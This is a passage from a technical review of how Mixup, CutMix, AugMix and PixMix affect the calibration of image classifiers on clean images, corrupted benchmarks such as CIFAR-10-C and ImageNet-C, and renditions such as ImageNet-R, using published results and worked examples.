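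*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) tested Mixup on clean images from several datasets and found lower expected calibration error (ECE) than with ordinary training when the mixing parameter α was well chosen. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.023 for the baseline, 0.019 for Mixup at α = 0.4 and 0.100 at α = 1, where the network was underconfident. On CIFAR-100, ECE was 0.049 for the baseline, 0.035 at α = 0.5 and 0.091 at α = 1. On ImageNet, Mixup gave better calibration than other ways of softening labels with a ResNeXt-101 but not with a ResNet-50. Blending images as usual but giving each blend the full label of the nearer image did not bring the same calibration benefit, so the blended labels are an important part of the effect.

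The effect may carry over to clean images because the network rarely sees one during training. At α = 1, nearly every training picture contains a visible second image and has a label below 1. If the network's output changes smoothly, its confidence on a clean photograph will stay near what it learned for slightly blended ones. Thulasidasan and colleagues add that a blend can happen to resemble a real image of some class, in which case the network learns a soft label for something close to a clean image. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) attributes the calibration gain to the geometric arrangement of the last layer's activations. These explanations are plausible, but none proves that the effect carries over to clean test images.

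Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved part of the link. Since λ and 1 − λ have the same distribution, every blend can be written as image $i$ with the larger weight plus a random partner with the smaller one. Averaging over partners and weights gives image $i$ the label

$$\bar{y} + \bar{w}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label of the training set. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, the entry for the correct class is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775, as in the calculation above. The image shrinks towards the average training image by the same factor. Their theorem states that Mixup is exactly the same as training on these shrunken images and labels with a particular random noise added to both. It holds for any network and any loss.

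The shrunken labels are a form of *label smoothing*, an older method that moves a fixed share of each label to the other classes. Carratino and colleagues proved that label smoothing makes predictions less certain on average, but only for linear models trained with cross-entropy. For deep networks tested on clean images, the evidence for this effect comes from experiments.

Their own correction shrinks each test image as training did and scales up the network's outputs by a factor of $1/\bar{w}$, which amounts to a temperature below 1 when the classes are equally common. On clean ImageNet images, this cut the ECE of a ResNet-50 trained at α = 0.5 from 0.071 to 0.028, which suggests that the network had been underconfident. At α = 0.25, it slightly raised the ECE, from 0.024 to 0.029. The analysis covers only test images from the same source as the training images, and the correction does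 worse than plain Mixup as corruption grows.

Label softness alone does not explain a network's confidence on clean images, because CutMix also softens labels but gives much lower calibration error than Mixup. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, and RMS calibration error on clean images averaged 5.7% for the baseline, 4.2% for CutMix and 13.9% for Mixup. Perhaps networks can tell CutMix's sharp-edged composites from clean photographs more easily than they can Mixup's blends. Another possible reason is that people often apply CutMix to only half of the CIFAR training batches, which would halve the softening.

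Later work agrees that Mixup can lower confidence too far. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports cases where Mixup worsens calibration, and *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) finds that models quickly become underconfident as α grows. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) points out that when a network can't tell two similar blends apart, some losses fit one blend's label better than the other's, which biases overall confidence in one direction. *RegMixup* (2022) modifies the method by using Mixup as a regularizer.

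I would therefore treat α as a calibration setting as well as an accuracy setting.

### A theorem on when Mixup helps

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that Mixup can lower ECE in a setting much simpler than image classification. Their assumptions are:

- There are two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each data point is a list of $p$ numbers from a normal distribution, centred at $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with the same known variance in every direction.
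- The classifier is linear. From $n$ training points it computes $\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and it predicts the sign of the score $v = \hat{\mu}^\top x$. With a variance of 1, it gives class +1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-2v})$.
- Both $n$ and $p$ are large, the ratio $p/n$ lies between two positive constants, and the length of $\mu$ is bounded.

Under these assumptions, with high probability over the training data, some choice of Beta distribution gives the Mixup classifier a lower ECE than the ordinary classifier.

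In the proof, blending the points and labels turns $\hat{\mu}$ into roughly $(1-t)\hat{\mu}$, where $t$ is the average of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. For Beta(α, α) this average is α/(2α + 1), so at α = 1 the estimate shrinks by a third. Its direction and the predictions hardly change, but every score becomes smaller, as if the logits had been divided by a temperature of 1.5.

The ordinary classifier needs this because estimation noise makes $\hat{\mu}$ too long. For a score $v$, the true probability of class +1 is

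$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2cv}}, \qquad c \approx \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + p/n}$$

The ordinary classifier acts as if $c$ were 1, and the Mixup classifier replaces it with $1-t$. Mixup helps if $1-t$ is closer to the true $c$. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$, α = 1 and a score of $v = 1$ before shrinking, the formulas give:

| Case | $c$ | Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, Mixup |
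| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $p/n = 0.5$ | 0.67 | 79% | 88% | 79% |
| $p/n = 0.01$ | 0.99 | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| $p/n = 0.5$, test classes half as far apart | 0.33 | 66% | 88% | 79% |

In the first row, Mixup happens to remove the overconfidence exactly. In the second, the classifier has enough data to be calibrated without Mixup, and adding Mixup makes it underconfident by nine points. Zhang, Deng and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed Beta setting, Mixup raises ECE when $p/n$ is small enough. They saw a similar pattern in fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where Mixup lowered the ECE of large networks but could raise that of small ones.

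The third row is an example of their result for shifted data. If the class centres move to $\mu'$ and $-\mu'$ at test time, some Beta setting still gives Mixup the lower ECE as long as

$$(\mu'-\mu)^\top\mu \le \frac{p}{2n}$$

This condition only excludes shifts that move the classes much further apart and so make the task easier, although they describe it as a limit on the size of the shift. A shift that brings the classes closer together always satisfies it. This makes sense because a harder test set makes an overconfident classifier more overconfident, and any shrinking then helps.

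The theorem guarantees only that Mixup does better than the ordinary classifier. In the third row the Mixup classifier is still overconfident by 13 points, although it was perfectly calibrated before the shift. The theorem also shows only that some α works, which may not be the α chosen on clean images. Snow, blur and JPEG compression do much more to a photograph than move two class centres, and they can change the size of a deep network's logits in ways that this model doesn't describe. Zhang, Deng and colleagues extend the main result to data that a nonlinear function generates from normal variables, provided the classifier can nearly undo that function, but this extension covers only unshifted data.

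### AugMix

AugMix blends an image only with altered copies of itself. Hendrycks and colleagues build each training picture as follows:

1. Make three altered copies. Each goes through a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations, such as rotation, translation or posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels), at random strengths.
2. Draw three weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several weights, and average the copies with these weights.
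3. Draw another weight $m$ from Beta(1, 1) and blend the average with the original image: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

Applying many operations in a row can move the result too far from the original, and the last step limits this. The operations exclude noise, blur, and changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness because these overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions.

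The second part of AugMix is an extra term in the loss. For each image the network predicts three lists of probabilities: $p_0$ for the original, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for two separate AugMix versions. With $\bar{p}$ as the average of the three lists, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

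and the full loss is

$$\text{loss}(p_0, y) + \eta\,\text{JS}$$

where η is a constant that sets the strength of the new term.

Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.8 and 0.4 on the two altered versions, with the rest going to "dog". The average is 0.7 and the divergence is 0.11. If all three probabilities were 0.7, the divergence would be zero.

The second term would also be zero if all three probabilities were 0.99, so it doesn't favour any particular level of confidence, but it can still lower confidence. The loss applies the label only to the original image, and the first term pushes that image's probability towards 1. If the network gives the altered versions lower probabilities, the second term pulls the original's probability down towards theirs.

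The extra loss term requires the network to process three versions of every image. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues left it out when they trained AugMix for the comparison in the PixMix paper, noting that it needs at least three times the memory per batch. "AugMix" therefore means different training recipes in the AugMix and PixMix papers, and a gap between their results may come from the missing term.

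### PixMix

PixMix brings in pictures that belong to no class at all. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 *feature visualizations*, which are synthetic pictures that strongly activate a particular neuron in an image network. Both have intricate structure, unlike random noise. The procedure is:

1. Start with the clean image or, half of the time, with an altered copy.
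2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random from 0 to $k$, with $k = 4$.
3. In each round, pick either a new altered copy of the clean image or a picture from the collection, and mix it in by addition or multiplication.
4. Train on the result with the original label.

If $x$ is the current picture and $z$ the one to mix in, the two operations are, in simplified form,

$$x \leftarrow a x + b z \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \leftarrow x^{a} z^{b}$$

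applied to each pixel. The numbers $a$ and $b$ come independently from Beta distributions that depend on the setting β, and they need not add up to 1. Multiplication keeps dark areas of either picture dark, somewhat like laying one slide over another.

If every random choice is equally likely, a tenth of the training images stay unchanged, and about 61% are mixed with at least one fractal or feature visualization. The values of $k$ and β seem to have little effect on accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the error stayed between 30.5% and 31.6% for every combination of $k$ from 2 to 4 and β from 3 to 5.

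### Better calibration without soft labels

AugMix and PixMix alter the training images but not their labels. They can still improve calibration, most directly by keeping accuracy up on corrupted images. A network becomes overconfident on these images when its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. If accuracy falls less, the gap between confidence and accuracy will be smaller even if confidence stays the same.

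Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part of AugMix contributes to accuracy, using a Wide ResNet. The first row of additions, random operations, applies a single chain without blending:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and Jensen-Shannon loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
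| Blended chains | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended chains and Jensen-Shannon loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Varied operations account for most of AugMix's accuracy gain on CIFAR-10-C, and blending and the consistency loss each add a few points. If the baseline and AugMix networks both had an average confidence of 92% on these images, a figure chosen only for illustration, the baseline would be overconfident by 18.9 points and AugMix by 3.2. The experiment measured only error, and each part of AugMix may also change confidence, so the results do not show which part improves calibration.

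AugMix also makes predictions more stable. CIFAR-10-P consists of short sequences in which an image changes gradually, for example by getting brighter. The predicted class changed between neighbouring frames 4.3% of the time for the baseline and 1.6% for AugMix, averaged over four networks. Stability helps calibration only if the predictions are mostly right, because a network that predicts the same wrong class with 99% confidence in every frame is stable but badly calibrated.

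Label-preserving methods can also lower confidence by making the training images harder. Suppose a network gets 90% of its heavily altered training images right and can't tell which ones it gets wrong. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest at a confidence of 90%, even though every label assigns 100% to one class. The loss doesn't limit confidence in this way for an ordinary network that has fitted all its training images. This argument is based on the loss function, and how well it applies to a test corruption probably depends on how much that corruption resembles the training alterations.

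The PixMix ablations also measured calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Blending in only altered copies of the training image gave an error of 34.1% and an RMS calibration error of 15.5%, while blending in only fractals and feature visualizations gave 31.1% and 6.0%. Error differed by three points and calibration error by more than nine, so the better accuracy can't account for most of the improvement in calibration. Blending in fractals and feature visualizations seems to lower the network's confidence in its predictions.

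Combining Mixup or CutMix with AugMix or PixMix can improve or worsen calibration. Adding CutMix to PixMix lowered the RMS calibration error on clean CIFAR-100 images from 7.0% to 4.4% and slightly improved accuracy. Applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%.

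## Testing as image corruptions grow stronger

A method's calibration advantage on clean images poorly predicts its calibration on corrupted ones. The advantage of AugMix and PixMix over the baseline is modest on clean images and usually much larger on corrupted ones. Mixup can have more than twice the baseline's calibration error on clean images but half the baseline's error on corrupted ones. The main measurements are early results from convolutional networks, dating from 2019 to 2023.

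### Clean and corrupted averages

For the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with each method: an all-convolutional network, a DenseNet, a Wide ResNet and a ResNeXt. These are the averages over the four:

| Training | RMS calibration error, clean | RMS calibration error, CIFAR-10-C | Classification error, clean | Classification error, CIFAR-10-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
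| Baseline | 5.7% | 23.0% | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% | 5.1% | 12.5% |

Comparing Mixup and the baseline only on clean images would favor the baseline, which has twice Mixup's calibration error on corrupted images. AugMix has the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted images, though its error still more than doubles under corruption.

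Mixup and AugMix both have a lower calibration error than the baseline on CIFAR-10-C for all four networks. CutMix is less consistent. It lowers calibration error from 27.6% to 17.8% for the Wide ResNet but raises it from 16.4% to 19.6% for the ResNeXt, so its average advantage of 3.4 points may depend heavily on which networks were tested.

For the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They tested on ImageNet-C and also on ImageNet-C-bar, the set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. The figures are RMS calibration errors:

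| Training | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 5.6% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Mixup | 5.8% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| CutMix | 6.2% | 9.1% | 15.3% |
| AugMix | 4.5% | 9.2% | 15.0% |
| PixMix | 3.6% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

Mixup and CutMix are slightly worse than the baseline on clean images but clearly better on both corrupted sets. They don't improve on the baseline under every kind of shift, and are far worse on the drawings of ImageNet-R. PixMix is best in every column, and its lead is largest on ImageNet-C-bar.

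The same paper has results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the baseline is badly calibrated even on clean images:

| Training | Clean CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 14.6% | 31.2% |
| Mixup | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| CutMix | 12.2% | 29.3% |
| AugMix | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| PixMix | 7.0% | 8.1% |

Here Mixup does beat the baseline on clean images. It also beats AugMix under corruption, although AugMix does better than Mixup on CIFAR-10-C in both papers. PixMix again has the lowest error throughout.

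### More accuracy or less confidence

Calibration error on corrupted images can fall because the network gets more of them right or because it becomes less confident. The published tables don't include average confidence, but comparing the drop in classification error with the drop in calibration error gives a rough idea of which reason matters more. Both drops are in percentage points relative to the baseline, and a minus sign means the error rose.

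| Test set and paper | Training | Drop in classification error | Drop in calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C, AugMix paper | Mixup | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| | CutMix | −1.3 | 3.4 |
| | AugMix | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| CIFAR-10-C, PixMix paper | Mixup | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| | CutMix | −0.1 | 4.1 |
| | AugMix | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| | PixMix | 16.9 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C, PixMix paper | Mixup | 2.0 | 18.2 |
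| | CutMix | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| | AugMix | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| | PixMix | 19.5 | 23.1 |

For AugMix, classification error and calibration error drop by about the same amount, as they would if an AugMix network were as confident as the baseline on corrupted images but got more of them right. Mixup gets only 2 more images in 100 right on CIFAR-100-C, yet its calibration error falls by 18 points, so lower confidence must account for most of that drop. CutMix gets slightly more corrupted images wrong than the baseline but still has a lower calibration error, which also suggests lower confidence. PixMix seems to benefit from both higher accuracy and lower confidence, though mainly from accuracy.

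This test is rough because RMS calibration error also counts errors that cancel out in the average confidence gap. But two other methods in the same tables support the idea that lower confidence is enough to produce Mixup's pattern. Outlier Exposure trains a network to be uncertain on a separate collection of unrelated pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it lowered classification error on CIFAR-10-C by 1.3 points and calibration error by 9.7 points, from 22.7% to 13.0%, with no improvement on clean images. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, gave a calibration error of 11.0% on clean CIFAR-10 and 11.9% on CIFAR-10-C in the AugMix paper. A small increase under corruption is not enough to recommend a method, since this network's calibration error was already high on clean images and it misclassified 17.3% of them.

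### A downward offset in confidence

The simplest explanation for Mixup's results is that it lowers confidence by a similar amount on all images. The baseline is only slightly overconfident on clean images, so this reduction makes the model underconfident. Under corruption the baseline becomes very overconfident, and the same reduction removes part of the excess.

This explanation fits the findings of Wen and colleagues, who observed that Mixup led to underconfidence on clean images and that overconfidence grew as corruption became stronger. However, their corruption results are for ensembles, so applying the explanation to single networks is an inference.

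A little algebra shows when the shift helps. Let $g(s)$ be the baseline's confidence gap at severity $s$, and suppose Mixup lowers the gap by a constant $\delta$. Mixup's gap is then $g(s) - \delta$, and it is the smaller of the two in absolute size when

$$|g(s) - \delta| < |g(s)|, \quad\text{which for a positive } \delta \text{ means}\quad g(s) > \frac{\delta}{2}$$

So Mixup is better calibrated than the baseline once the baseline's overconfidence $g(s)$ exceeds half the offset $\delta$. Mixup's calibration gap is zero where $g(s) = \delta$. Beyond that point Mixup is overconfident too, but its gap stays $\delta$ smaller than the baseline's however strong the corruption becomes.

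Take an invented baseline and Mixup network with the same accuracy at each of three severities:

| Severity | Accuracy | Baseline confidence | Baseline gap | Mixup confidence | Mixup gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 98% | +3 | 85% | −10 |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | +15 | 77% | +2 |
| 5 | 55% | 82% | +27 | 68% | +13 |

Mixup's absolute calibration gap goes from 10 points to 2 to 13 as severity increases, so a test only at severity 3 would make the network look almost perfectly calibrated. The offset between Mixup and the baseline is 13 points at the first two levels tested and 14 at the third. With a 13-point offset, the two networks have equal absolute gaps when the baseline's gap is 6.5 points, which happens somewhere between severities 1 and 3.

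Averaging over the three severities hides most of this. The average absolute gap is 15 points for the baseline and 8.3 for Mixup, so Mixup is better overall, but the average hides that it is seven points worse at severity 1. Averaging the signed gaps is more misleading. Mixup's average is then +1.7, because its underconfidence at one end of the severity range offsets its overconfidence at the other.

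An equal average also assumes that each severity is equally common in use. Suppose instead that a share $w$ of the images are like severity 1 and the rest are split evenly between the other two. The expected absolute gap is $3w + 21(1-w)$ for the baseline and $10w + 7.5(1-w)$ for Mixup. These are equal at $w = 0.66$, so the baseline is the better choice if more than about two thirds of the images are mildly corrupted. By this measure, the baseline would be better for a camera exposed to bad weather one day in ten, even though Mixup has the smaller average gap on the benchmark.

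The real figures fit a constant offset only loosely. If calibration error were just the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy, the baseline in the AugMix table would be overconfident by 5.7 points on clean images and Mixup underconfident by 13.9, an offset of 19.6. Subtracting that offset from the baseline's error of 23.0 on CIFAR-10-C predicts 3.4 for Mixup, but its reported error is 11.4. Part of the difference could come from averaging absolute errors, which don't cancel if Mixup is underconfident on mild corruptions and overconfident on strong ones. The offset could also shrink on hard images, where confidence is already lower. Plotting one Mixup network's signed gap at each severity could separate these possibilities, which the averages can't do.

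If label mixing lowers confidence, combining two label-mixing methods should lower it further, and *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this. On CIFAR-100, adding CutMix to Mixup raised RMS calibration error from 10.5% to 22.7%, although classification error fell slightly, from 20.5% to 20.2%. The paper does not report whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident, but underconfidence seems the most likely cause, since higher accuracy would by itself reduce overconfidence.

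Adding CutMix to PixMix works much better. In the PixMix paper, it lowered calibration error from 8.1% to 6.0% on CIFAR-100-C and from 8.9% to 5.9% on the C-bar version, with little change in classification error. Perhaps PixMix networks are still somewhat overconfident, and CutMix's small offset roughly corrects this. For AugMix on top of Mixup, Hendrycks and colleagues report only classification error, which was 13.3% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 11.2% for AugMix alone.

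### What the severity curves show

Curves by severity are available for AugMix and PixMix, both on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues plot RMS calibration error and Brier score for a ResNet-50 from severity 0 to 5. They describe AugMix's calibration error as "remarkably steady" under severe shifts, even as its classification error rises.

If calibration error stays level while accuracy drops, confidence must be dropping at about the same rate. This is a better result than a constant offset in confidence can give, since an offset shifts the signed gap between confidence and accuracy by the same amount at every corruption strength. Bins with few samples can't explain the level error either, because they bias it upward, and this bias grows as accuracy falls towards 50%.

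Hendrycks and colleagues report that PixMix's calibration error on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar grows with corruption severity, but much more slowly than the baseline's. This shows that PixMix's low average error does not come from a few mild severities on which any network would do well.

The two papers report averages for Mixup and CutMix. The AugMix paper leaves both methods out of its ImageNet experiments, and the PixMix paper discusses its curves only for PixMix and the baseline. The average is most likely to mislead for Mixup. Its 7.3% on ImageNet-C could come from a moderate error at every severity or from an error that falls and then rises with severity, as in the example, and the two cases need different corrections.

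AugMix's steady curve also seems inconsistent with the averages from the PixMix experiments, in which AugMix's calibration error rises from 4.5% on clean ImageNet to 9.2% on ImageNet-C. Both results are for a ResNet-50 on the same test images, but the training was different.

### Differences in training

The AugMix networks in the PixMix paper were trained without AugMix's consistency loss, a term that can lower confidence as well as improve accuracy. The paper's tables therefore show that PixMix beats AugMix's image blending, but not how it compares with the full AugMix method.

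On CIFAR-10, the missing term seems to make little difference. The full AugMix had a calibration error of 8.7% on CIFAR-10-C with a Wide ResNet, and the version without the term had 9.4% with a wider one. The term alone probably wouldn't close the gap between either figure and PixMix's 3.7%. It might close the gap on ImageNet-C, where PixMix leads by 2.9 points.

On CIFAR, both papers gave Mixup a weaker weight decay than the other methods. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that weaker decay tends to worsen calibration, mostly by increasing overconfidence. If that also holds for Mixup, the weaker decay made it less underconfident on clean images and more overconfident on strongly corrupted ones than the other methods' setting would have. With that setting, Mixup's advantage on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C would then have been larger, and its clean calibration error might have been even higher.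 Nobody can check this from the published tables, because they don't include a baseline with the weaker decay.

For the ImageNet tests in the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 90 more epochs with each method, at a low learning rate. Each network had therefore seen many unblended images with ordinary labels. This may be one reason why Mixup's calibration error on clean images is lower on ImageNet (5.8%) than on CIFAR-10 (13.9%), where Mixup was used from the start of training. A milder setting of α, which is usual on ImageNet, may be another. The AugMix paper's ImageNet networks were trained from scratch, which is a second possible source of the difference in AugMix's results between the two papers.

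Huang and colleagues provide a second set of averages on ImageNet-C. They also continued training a pretrained ResNet-50, but for 180 epochs, and used α = 0.2 for both Mixup and CutMix. The RMS calibration errors are:

| Training | PixMix paper, 90 epochs | IPMix paper, 180 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Mixup | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| CutMix | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| AugMix | 9.2% | 8.1% |
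| PixMix | 6.3% | 7.2% |

All four methods beat the baseline in both columns, and PixMix is best in both. The other three rank differently in each column, with AugMix last of the four in one and second in the other, so a difference of one or two points between Mixup, CutMix and AugMix on ImageNet-C should not decide the choice between them.

The second column is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two tables may share some networks or figures. Huang and colleagues report clean classification errors of 23.9%, 22.7% and 22.9% for the baseline, Mixup and CutMix, identical to those in the PixMix paper. Such a match would be surprising after training runs of different lengths.

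### How closely the training pictures resemble the corruptions

A network may do well on ImageNet-C because its training images happened to look like ImageNet-C. For example, AugMix's overlaid copies of an image can resemble blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix did particularly well on blur. With AlexNet's error set to 100, AugMix lowers the error from 84 to 66 on motion blur and from 80 to 66 on zoom blur.

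Mintun and colleagues worked out a way to measure this resemblance. They pass an image through a trained network and take the activations of its last hidden layer, $\hat{f}(x)$. A transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a blur, then has the average effect

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\bigr]$$

taken over a fixed sample of images. The *minimal sample distance* between a training augmentation and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest augmentation in a large random sample $A$:

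$$d = \min_{a \in A} \bigl\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \bigr\rVert$$

The minimum distance matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, a network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur was tested on impulse noise. Its classification error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between the averages of the training and test distributions would not have shown this, since it grows steadily as that share falls.

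They then trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and classification error was above 0.6, so the classifier generally made fewer errors when the augmentations were closer to the corruption. Brightness was an exception. Some of the matches are easy to see. For example, solarizing, which inverts bright pixels, helped against impulse noise.

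These experiments measured classification error. The PixMix tables make it possible to ask the same question about calibration, because they include the C-bar sets. The next table shows the percentage of the baseline's RMS calibration error that each method removes on the original corruptions and on the C-bar ones:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
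| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixup | 47% | 51% | 58% | 58% | 39% | 36% |
| CutMix | 18% | 21% | 6% | 14% | 24% | 26% |
| AugMix | 59% | 44% | 40% | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| PixMix | 84% | 76% | 74% | 71% | 48% | 72% |

On CIFAR, AugMix loses between a quarter and a third of its calibration benefit when the corruptions are less familiar, but on ImageNet it removes a slightly larger share of the calibration error on the less familiar set. The label-mixing methods lose almost none of their benefit anywhere. This fits the offset explanation well, since a general reduction in confidence does not depend on what the corruption looks like. AugMix's benefit comes largely from accuracy, which does depend on the type of corruption.

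PixMix helps much more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and four of the ten C-bar corruptions account for nearly three quarters of the total reduction in classification error there. Error falls from 86% to 48% on concentric sine waves, from 80% to 47% on a single-frequency pattern, from 77% to 48% on plasma noise and from 62% to 40% on blue noise. On the other six, it falls by between 4 and 13 points. Mintun and colleagues chose the C-bar set to be far from ImageNet-C, but the fractals and feature visualizations that PixMix mixes into training images may resemble the four corruptions with the largest drops more than they resemble anything in ImageNet-C. Plasma noise is itself a fractal pattern, and waves are common in feature visualizations.

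PixMix's benefit is similarly uneven on ImageNet-C. Again with AlexNet's error set to 100, Hendrycks and colleagues found that PixMix lowers the error from about 80 to about 52 on the three kinds of noise, but by only 2 to 6 points on the four kinds of blur. They do not break down the calibration figures by corruption type. Someone whose camera tends to go out of focus has little reason to expect the average benefit, and should test on blur separately.

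Training on noise that resembles the test corruptions can greatly improve accuracy on them but barely improve calibration. ANT, which trains on noise it learns to make as harmful as possible, lowers relative error on ImageNet-C from 78.2 to 67.0, close to PixMix's 65.8. On the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, its classification error is 61.0%, the same as the baseline's. Its calibration error is 10.3% on ImageNet-C and 19.3% on ImageNet-C-bar, each less than two points below the baseline.

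The PixMix ablations on CIFAR-100-C also suggest that resemblance is not the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the usual mixing pictures with other collections and kept the blending procedure:

| Pictures mixed in | Classification error | RMS calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random squares ("dead leaves") | 36.2% | 15.8% |
| Images from an untrained generator | 37.3% | 14.9% |
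| 300,000 assorted photographs | 34.5% | 12.9% |
| Black-and-white fractals | 33.9% | 12.0% |
| Colour fractals | 32.3% | 8.7% |
| Feature visualizations | 30.3% | 9.9% |
| Colour fractals and feature visualizations | 30.5% | 8.1% |

They attribute the advantage of the last three rows to structural complexity. The experiment does not rule out that these collections help because they resemble the corruptions, since nobody measured how far each collection is from them. Feature visualizations alone give the lowest classification error, but colour fractals alone give a lower calibration error than feature visualizations do, so accuracy and calibration do not depend on quite the same properties of a collection.

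### A more recent test of Mixup

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, compared Mixup with more than a dozen other training methods on newer code. CutMix, AugMix and PixMix were not among them. On clean images, Mixup did much better than in the earlier papers:

| Network | CIFAR-10 ECE, baseline | CIFAR-10 ECE, Mixup | CIFAR-100 ECE, baseline | CIFAR-100 ECE, Mixup |
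| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 4.11% | 1.74% | 14.36% | 4.82% |
| ResNet-110 | 4.06% | 4.27% | 17.85% | 5.40% |
| Wide ResNet | 4.02% | 1.35% | 11.74% | 4.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 3.68% | 2.25% | 16.04% | 4.80% |

Mixup has the lower ECE in seven of the eight comparisons. It now beats the baseline on CIFAR-10, and the strength of the blending is a more likely reason than the change from RMS error to ECE, which can't easily explain the result. Like earlier studies, Ni and colleagues found Mixup's calibration highly sensitive to α, which controls the blending strength. They used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

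The study also tested on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C and plotted the results. It reports that most methods did worse under severe corruption, while the ECE of its own method stayed relatively low. That method freezes the trained network and trains only a new final classifier, with a random part of the classifier's weights switched off in each epoch. The study gives no separate figures for Mixup under corruption, so it updates the older papers' comparison only for clean images.

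The clean results suggest a risk in choosing α by clean calibration alone. A weak setting that gives a good ECE on clean images probably does so because its offset is small, and a small offset can't remove much overconfidence when corruptions grow stronger. In the invented example, an offset of 3 points would make the network perfectly calibrated at severity 1 but leave a gap of 12 points at severity 3 and 24 at severity 5.

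## Testing on drawings, sketches and new photographs

The corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as blur and noise, alter existing photographs. Cartoons, sketches and newly taken photographs differ from the training images in other ways, so good calibration on ImageNet-C may not carry over to them. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, AugMix and PixMix are better calibrated than the baseline in every comparison below. Two papers find Mixup much worse calibrated than the baseline, while two others find it better.

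### The conflict over ImageNet-R

In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an RMS calibration error of 19.7% for the baseline on ImageNet-R, 44.6% for Mixup and 43.5% for CutMix. This is surprising, because the same Mixup network had an error of only 7.3% on ImageNet-C, well below the baseline's 12.0%. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in the IPMix paper. But in *RegMixup*, Mixup has a lower AdaECE than the baseline, both with and without temperature scaling. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, also found a lower error for Mixup, without temperature scaling. All these results are for a ResNet-50:

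| Source | Measure | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | PixMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | RMS error | 19.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | RMS error | 19.9% | 41.7% | 44.2% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
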